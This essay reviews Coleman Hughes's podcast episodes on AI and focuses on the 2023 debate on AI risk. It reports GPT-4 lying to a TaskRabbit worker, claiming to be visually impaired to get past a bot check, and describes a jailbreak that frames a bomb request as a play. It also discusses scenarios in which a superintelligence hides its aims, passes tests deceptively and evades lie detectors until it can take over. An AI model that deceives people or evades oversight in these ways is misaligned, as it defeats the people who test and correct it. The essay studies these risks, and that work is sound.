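| Late 2025 | Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn co-founder | Politics and deepfakes |
| December 22, 2025 | None (listeners' questions) | Jobs |
| February 2, 2026 | Jamie Metzl, writer on biotechnology | Jobs and ethics |
| March 2, 2026 | Yuval Levin, political theorist | Politics |
| March 30, 2026 | Tyler Cowen, economist | Investment |
| April 20, 2026 | Ashley Rindsberg, journalist | Bias in AI's sources |
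| June 1, 2026 | Aman Verjee, venture capitalist | Investment |

The table lists 18 of the 241 episodes published by mid-May 2026, or about 7 percent. Even that share overstates Hughes's interest in AI, because it is usually one of many subjects in an episode. He described only two episodes as being "all about" AI, the one with Chellappa and the July 2023 debate, though the episode with Bateman comes close to being entirely about it.

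This count is based on episode descriptions, which can easily leave out part of an hour-long conversation. Six descriptions from around 2024 and early 2025 contain only links, ticket offers or appeals for money. One of them is for the episode with Lonsdale, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir and could well have talked about AI. Sam Harris came back in March 2026 for an episode described as being about the biggest risks facing humanity. Its description lists a possible war with Iran, jihadists with nuclear weapons and the falling birth rate, but not AI, although Harris gave a well-known TED talk in 2016 about losing control of it. AI may not have come up, or whoever wrote the description may have thought Iran would attract more listeners that month.

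### From Chellappa to the 2023 debate

Hughes had discussed AI on the show at least five times before he said that it worried him. The most relevant of those conversations was with MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A few months before Hughes interviewed Chellappa, he and MacAskill discussed whether people alive today have duties to the billions who may live over the next several thousand years, and what futures AI might bring.

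He introduced the Chellappa episode much more personally. "Several recent stories about AI have shocked and worried me," he wrote, naming three. Deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, were going viral on TikTok. An AI had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game that players win by negotiating and often lying. Programs were turning a line of text into pictures that he thought rivaled or beat the work of human designers. He credited the pictures to generative adversarial networks, although most of the image generators that became popular that year used a newer method, diffusion.

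All three stories are about AI deceiving people or replacing them at work, and none is about AI escaping human control. Hughes listed that subject last among his topics, as "the so-called alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He also listed whether an AI could discriminate by race, which connects the episode to his main subject. A facial recognition program may work less well on darker faces even if nobody told it to consider race, so disregarding race wouldn't be enough to make it fair. Someone would have to test it on people of different races.

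Hughes returned to AI several times in the first half of 2023. Farahany persuaded him that devices already exist that can read brain activity well enough to reveal what a person thinks or feels, and they discussed what might be possible if these were combined with AI. He and Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, talked about how science makes progress and discussed AI at the end.

In their interview, Hughes and Bloom discussed what AI implies for rival theories of human language. Some linguists, most famously Noam Chomsky, hold that children could not learn grammar as quickly as they do unless they were born with much of it. Chatbots write grammatical sentences without any such built-in grammar, which looks like evidence against the theory, but they learn from far more language than any child hears. Hughes and Bloom also discussed the definition of intelligence and the dangers of misalignment,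 which Hughes took up again with Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson in July. He admitted in his introduction to that debate that certain corners of the internet had already "beaten to death" the topic of AI safety. The July episode is the only one whose description mentions human extinction from AI.

### Art, jobs and money since the relaunch

No episode description mentions AI again until mid-2025. Hughes may have discussed it during those two years in episodes whose descriptions give few details. About twenty others have fuller descriptions, but most date from the months right after the debate, so they show only that he didn't follow it up immediately.

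When Hughes returned to AI, he mostly asked about effects that people could already see. Bateman argued that AI was warping Hollywood and connected this to an older complaint about studios that rely on algorithms. Many viewers now scroll on their phones while they watch, and in her view this pushes filmmakers toward louder and shallower stories. Hughes spent much of his conversation with Hoffman, a former member of OpenAI's board, on Hoffman's belief that President Trump's Justice Department wanted to indict him. Hughes also brought up AI as one reason that people have become so suspicious of what they see and read.

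Hughes talked about jobs while answering listeners' questions in an episode that Audible dates to December 22, 2025. The subject came up again six weeks later in "Designer Babies and AI Jobs Are No Longer Sci-Fi", in which Metzl, a former national security official, also discussed gene editing and embryo selection. According to the episode's description, the hardest questions about these technologies are likely to be moral ones. Levin discussed "the coming politics of AI" in an interview about what conservatism means today.

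Rindsberg was concerned about where AI systems get their information. He said that small groups of anonymous editors control many of Wikipedia's most political articles, and that about 40 of them had made over a million edits to its coverage of Israel and Palestine. AI companies train their systems on Wikipedia, so a slant in those articles can reach people who never read Wikipedia. That is plausible, but Wikipedia is only one of many sources, and edit counts don't measure how much of the slant carries over into a chatbot's answers.

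Cowen and Verjee both discussed whether AI is a financial bubble. Verjee, who worked at Lehman Brothers and in the early days of PayPal, came on to talk about his history of financial bubbles, though his episode's title, "Why You Shouldn't Be Scared of AI", sounds like a reply to Yudkowsky. The description in Audible's *Is America's Racial Reckoning Over?* (2026) lists two questions about AI, whether it is a bubble and how it will end. An investor could be right that AI companies are worth their price and not know whether their products are safe. If anything, there is more reason to ask Yudkowsky's question when the technology works well.

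AI came up more often in 2026 than before, in four of the first 25 episodes, compared with four of 51 in 2023. But the episode descriptions have become less useful for learning what Hughes thinks. He used to write them in the first person, often with his own reaction, while most from spring 2026 refer to him as "Coleman" and only summarize the guest. AI is also not among the specialties on his author page at The Free Press. His statement that he was "shocked and worried" in late 2022 is still the clearest opinion of AI in any of the descriptions, and he wrote it before most people had used a chatbot. The July 2023 debate gives a better idea of what worried him, because a transcript records the questions he asked.

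## Hughes's questions in the 2023 debate on AI risk

Hughes released "Will AI Destroy Us?" on July 28, 2023, four months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The description in Conversations With Coleman's *Will AI Destroy Us?* (2023) lists alignment, human extinction and the nature of intelligence among the topics. Hughes had set up the discussion about a month earlier, according to Aaronson's *Archive for July, 2023* (2023). Aaronson's blog post, *Will AI Destroy Us?*, includes a full transcript, which he made by having GPT-4 tidy up YouTube's subtitles and then correcting the result by hand.

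Aaronson guessed that Hughes had wanted three panelists who differed as much as possible but all accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. If so, Hughes succeeded, but nobody on the panel spoke for critics who think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked on the problem for two decades. He said that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can read or reliably shape a system's goals. He also said that an AI much smarter than people and indifferent to them would probably kill everyone. He wanted a treaty to put all AI training chips in monitored data centers and ban training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Countries would have to be ready to destroy a data center that broke the rules.

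Marcus expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, perhaps in ten years or a thousand, but thought it would be hard to kill every human. He worried more about mediocre systems with too much power, which might, for example, spread misinformation that leads to an accidental nuclear war.

Aaronson, who was on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, said he was agnostic about almost everything except AI's importance. He favored research on smaller problems, where experiments can show whether a solution works, and feared that threatening airstrikes to prevent a catastrophe could cause one.

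### Everyday harm and human survival

Hughes began by saying that ChatGPT seemed pretty nice and that he used it every day, and he asked what the big fear was. Yudkowsky agreed that ChatGPT probably couldn't kill everyone. He said engineers would keep making AI more capable as long as that was true.

Hughes then distinguished two meanings of alignment. The everyday meaning is whether a technology does more good than harm, and his example was the effect of smartphones and social media on teenage girls' mental health. The other, which he called "capital 'A' alignment," is whether people are creating something that would view them like ants. He asked how real that second problem was, since it can sound like science fiction.

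Yudkowsky replied that if anyone could guarantee that AI would do no more harm than social media, the world should go ahead and enjoy the benefits. He thought that younger researchers were working on small problems because they couldn't solve the large one, and that their solutions wouldn't scale. He later said that language models might well stop making things up, but that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, could still kill everyone because the two problems were different.

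Hughes asked Aaronson and Marcus whether work on the smaller problems was therefore pointless. Aaronson said that science has always advanced by breaking a hopeless problem into pieces until one of them is solvable, though he conceded that there might not be time. Marcus called the present a dress rehearsal. He had expected Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Sydney when it behaved strangely. Microsoft didn't, which persuaded him that governments should start drafting treaties before they need them.

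The distinction is useful for separating the stakes, but the smartphone example isn't about alignment in the usual sense, because an app that keeps a teenager scrolling may be doing exactly what its makers intend. Marcus gave a better example of an everyday failure, in which people program a system to do one thing and it does something similar but not quite the same. That can happen with a weak system or a very powerful one, so researchers might learn something about the large problem from the small ones.

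### Whether intelligence is a single scale

About 21 minutes into the Conversations with Coleman recording, Hughes next questioned the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle new problems across most fields about as well as a person. He imagined "artificial general athleticism", a robot better than LeBron James at basketball and better than the world's best at curling, soccer and archery. He said it would be strange to describe that robot as having reached a point on one scale. Engineers would presumably have to build each skill separately and then combine them in one machine without the skills interfering with each other.

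Marcus agreed that intelligence has many dimensions. He saw coping with unfamiliar problems as the core of general intelligence, and said GPT-4 was poor at this. His example was chess, where GPT-4 still made illegal moves even though its training data included the rules and a great many games.

Aaronson had the better answer to the part about building each skill separately. He said verbal, mathematical and other abilities could have turned out to be unrelated, but that in practice they hadn't. OpenAI trained GPT on most of the text on the open internet, using one method, and the same system learned to write code, solve high-school word problems and compose poetry. GPT-4 had more of this general ability than GPT-3, which had more than GPT-2. Marcus objected that GPT did none of these things very reliably. That was true, but it didn't support the analogy, since nobody had built the skills one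 at a time.

Hughes was right that "smarter than a human" is a vague threshold, but Yudkowsky's case doesn't depend on a precise one. He compared humans with chimpanzees, and said that comparisons get confusing as a machine approaches the human level and become clear again once it is well past it. The abilities he listed for that stage included strategy, cunning and manipulating people. A machine with those abilities could be dangerous even if it were very bad at other things, such as curling.

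The vagueness led to disagreement almost immediately. Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was plainly dumber than an adult or even a teenager, and Hughes said that wasn't obvious to him. Marcus cited chess again and added that a person can write a biography without inventing things. Hughes thought these examples were cherry-picked. He said that GPT would be much more useful to him than a smart 14-year-old if he were writing an op-ed for the New York Times.

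Marcus replied that GPT could piece together an op-ed from text it had memorized and would do worse on a topic where it couldn't. Yudkowsky said that Hughes would be doing all the parts that were hard for GPT-4. People with a math problem would also rather have a calculator than another person. This is a good reply because it separates being useful to a writer from being intelligent. But Hughes had also asked which of these examples should be the test of who is smarter, and nobody chose one. Yudkowsky eventually said that this part of the conversation had no natural end, and moved on.

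### Whether small disasters would come first

Hughes's most important argument was about how much warning people would get. Marcus had just asked why a super-genius machine would set out to annihilate humanity. Yudkowsky answered that training a system to be capable tends to give it goals, even if nobody trains it to have them, because wanting things is an effective way of getting them. He gave the example of evolution, which selected only for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

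Hughes asked about timing rather than goals. He said that no single hair's loss makes a man bald and no single pixel on a gray scale marks where white ends, yet Yudkowsky seemed to assume that a system either could destroy everyone or couldn't. Hughes suggested that people might first encounter something only slightly smarter than themselves ("maybe it can kill five people at most") and then work out how to intervene before anything worse came along.

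He called this a case of the continuum fallacy, which doesn't quite fit. The fallacy is to deny a real difference because it has no sharp boundary, such as denying that some men are bald because no one can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Yudkowsky could accept that capability is a continuum and still say that some systems would be able to kill everyone. Hughes's argument depends on whether gradual growth gives people time to learn, not on whether the label fits.

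Yudkowsky first joked that, by the same logic, large thefts should never happen, because you could hand people five dollars and then trust a billion to those who didn't steal it. Aaronson pointed out that anyone who did steal a billion had probably been dishonest earlier, and that nobody had acted on it soon enough.

Hughes then clarified his analogy. The first fraud is for $10,000, and people build systems to prevent another. A somewhat smarter criminal gets past them, the systems improve, and by the time someone tries a billion-dollar fraud, they are good enough to stop it. This improved the analogy, since Yudkowsky's five-dollar test was about whether to trust one person, while Hughes was describing how a whole society gets better at defending itself. Marcus said Hughes had identified an important question, which was how many chances people would get to try again.

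Yudkowsky's serious answer was that there is no particular minute when a superintelligence arrives. He said that at some point, though, a system becomes smart enough to know "not to play its hand early". If its aims conflict with people's, and developers keep increasing its power without changing those aims, its best strategy is to cooperate until it expects to win, like the criminal in Hughes's analogy who passes up a $10,000 fraud and waits for a billion-dollar one. The system's abilities would grow gradually, but its behavior would look fine until the end.

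Hughes's argument requires AI to improve slowly enough for people to respond, and continuous improvement can still be fast. David Wecker, a reader of Aaronson's blog, commented that the continuum argument would fail if AI's intelligence grew geometrically. Yudkowsky had also suggested that progress might snowball once AI was better than people at building the next AI. Hughes's argument also requires at least some dangerous systems to show signs of danger while they are weak, and the defenses people develop against them to work on smarter ones. Defenses against fraud often do work on smarter criminals, but those criminals and the investigators are all human.

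Yudkowsky's scenario also has demanding conditions. The system must have lasting aims that conflict with people's and understand that revealing them would be a mistake. It must also expect either to keep those aims as it gets stronger or to be replaced by systems that share them. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI without that expectation might warn people not to build its successors, or try to take over too early and fail. Finally, the system must hide its plans from people who can examine its internal workings. Another reader, Antoine Deleforge, doubted that this was possible, since people could always read and change every number in the system. Bill Benzon doubted that a language model could know its own abilities well enough to conceal them, because the models of 2023 didn't carry memories from one session to the next.

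Marcus objected that being very smart doesn't make a machine malicious or deceitful. Yudkowsky said that it wouldn't need to want anyone dead, only to want things that don't require humans to survive. When Marcus asked why programmers couldn't hard-code a rule against annihilating humanity, Yudkowsky said, "We don't know how." Marcus agreed, and said that the outcome would depend on whether researchers solved that problem before smart machines arrived. He also proposed a practical test, saying that people could already make malicious versions of GPT-4, so perhaps nobody should build GPT-5 or GPT-6 until developers could control those. Yudkowsky said that a smart enough AI would pass such a test by giving the answers its examiners wanted. Marcus conceded this, but said that failing the test would still be a good reason to stop.

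Aaronson added a possible defense that Hughes hadn't mentioned. If GPT-10 were the first dangerous superintelligence, many people would already have GPT-9 and could use it to protect themselves. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with humans rather than with GPT-10. Aaronson said he didn't know, but that Yudkowsky's certainty was "the one place where I really get off the train". He and Marcus both accepted that humanity was in deep trouble if it really had only one try, but they doubted that it did.

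Hughes returned to gradual growth with another analogy, a baby who develops over one lifetime into the smartest being that has ever lived. Each of its skills would improve at its own pace, and it wasn't obvious to him that anyone would have to get everything right the first time. Yudkowsky started to agree, then said people would still have to get it right the first time, especially if only this person kept getting smarter, but that with a human they would have a decent chance. The analogy is weaker than the one about fraud. A baby is born with human instincts and raised by adults who remain far more capable than it is for years, and Yudkowsky was worried about a mind with neither safeguard.

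Hughes got the most useful evidence on warnings near the end, when he asked what an AI safety researcher does all day. He said he could picture this for a worried climate scientist. Aaronson described his own work on watermarks, hidden statistical signals that would identify text as AI-generated. He also described a kind of lie detector from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. The researchers trained a language model to give false answers and found that its inner layers still represented the true ones. Aaronson added that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. GPT-4 couldn't copy itself or hack into other systems, but it worked out how to hire a person through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs service, to solve a test designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired.

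That was the closest the discussion came to Hughes's example of a $10,000 fraud, a small deception that people caught because they were looking for it. Yudkowsky accepted that a lie detector might go off if the AI wasn't yet smart enough to get around it. "Now what?" he asked. He expected developers to carry on anyway because they feared China would get ahead, and Marcus shared that worry.

By this point Yudkowsky was relying on a second argument, that people may ignore warnings. Hughes's fraud analogy doesn't address this, because a bank saves money by stopping fraud, while an AI company that stops work after a warning may lose its market to a competitor. Hughes's argument is still a sound objection to near-certainty, which requires every dangerous system to stay hidden or every warning to fail. It gives much less reason to feel safe, since gradual progress doesn't guarantee that the first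 serious failure will be small.

### Whether user ratings make AI safer

Marcus thought large language models were a dead end for alignment because developers can't put explicit rules into them. Hughes interrupted, "at the risk of asking a stupid question". He said that huge numbers of people tell ChatGPT whether its answers were helpful and it changes as a result, and asked whether this wasn't a decentralized way of making it more aligned.

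Aaronson confirmed that OpenAI used the votes for further training, but said a more important step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had come before ChatGPT's release. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. Hundreds of contractors had rated tens of thousands of answers, checking whether they were helpful and whether they contained things like racist abuse or bomb-making instructions. Aaronson said this gave the model at least "a semblance of morality". The process was less decentralized than Hughes suggested, since OpenAI had decided what the contractors should look for.

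Marcus called the result a fig leaf and pointed out that people could easily get around it. GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but might help if the user said it was for a character in a play. Yudkowsky expected developers to fix that. He objected that what makes a person press thumbs up is a matter of fact, which any sufficiently smart system can learn without caring about the person. He asked whether a system that learns to please its operators when they are watching would also do what they want when they aren't.

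Aaronson considered that an open question, and Hughes's suggestion doesn't answer it. Ratings can teach a model what people approve of, but they can't show why it complies. They may also reward the wrong thing. Social media companies also learn from their users' reactions, and Hughes had begun the discussion by saying the results were probably bad for teenage girls.

### A superintelligence that cares about people

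Hughes also suggested that if a superintelligence could plausibly destroy humanity, perhaps one could also understand people deeply and want them to be as happy as possible. He asked what that world would look like. Yudkowsky said that such a superintelligence would wire up everyone's pleasure centers. Hughes said he meant something more like a parent who wants a child to be happy.

Marcus would rather have machines work on Alzheimer's disease, because that goal was less likely to be specified badly. Hughes said he wasn't proposing to give the machine a task, since the panel had already imagined superintelligences with their own desires. Marcus didn't want machines to work out their desires without human involvement, and Hughes agreed. Yudkowsky said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a superintelligence that did anything they could coherently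 describe. He still hoped humanity would fill the galaxies with happy, intelligent life, but wanted to make people smarter before anyone built GPT-8.

Good and bad outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to get a good one. Even a caring AI might not be welcome. One of Aaronson's readers mentioned "With Folded Hands", a story in which machines help people so much that life is no longer worth living. Another, Danylo Yakymenko, defended Hughes's question and compared his benevolent AI to the Christian God, who is also far more powerful than people and beyond their understanding.

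Aaronson hoped that AI would solve some of the mysteries of the universe, and named the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He said it was fine if AI had to be the one to prove it. He had spent a year trying and failing to get original scientific insights from GPT-4. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independently written checkers accepted the full proof that day, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians and programmers certified it the next day in the Lean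 and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is also relevant to Marcus's complaint about reliability. A model that makes mistakes can still produce a result people can trust if a separate program checks it, although no such program can check whether an AI is hiding its aims.

### Reactions

Aaronson thought the debate went well because the alliances kept shifting. Sometimes he and Marcus argued against Yudkowsky, sometimes he and Yudkowsky argued against Marcus, and occasionally the other two argued against him. He also repeated a joke by someone on X who had found the episode almost bearable after skipping all the parts where Aaronson talked.

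Hughes gave Aaronson the last word on the main question, and Aaronson stressed that all three guests considered alignment research important. Marcus said he rarely agreed with Aaronson but agreed with all of that. Yudkowsky said the field was falling far behind and needed to back off. Hughes then asked for ten seconds of advice for a talented 18-year-old. Marcus recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and Aaronson recommended computer science, math and a new idea. Yudkowsky advised learning to look for what will go wrong, including in one's own arguments.

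The comments under the transcript came from readers of a guest's blog, and most were about AI rather than Hughes. One reader called him "a calm coherent thinker" and praised how he ran the discussion. Another liked how civil it was compared with arguments on Twitter. A third gave up about halfway through, complaining that the discussion was repetitive and that podcasts are a poor way to settle complicated questions.

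The sharpest criticism came from a reader called Shmi, who thought the guests mainly disagreed about when a "fire alarm" should stop further work on more powerful AI. Shmi regretted that they had turned to politics just as they reached that technical question. Hughes could have pressed Yudkowsky at that point on what would count as an alarm, since he had raised the subject of early warnings himself. But the turn to politics was still relevant, because an alarm helps only if someone is willing to stop work when it goes off.
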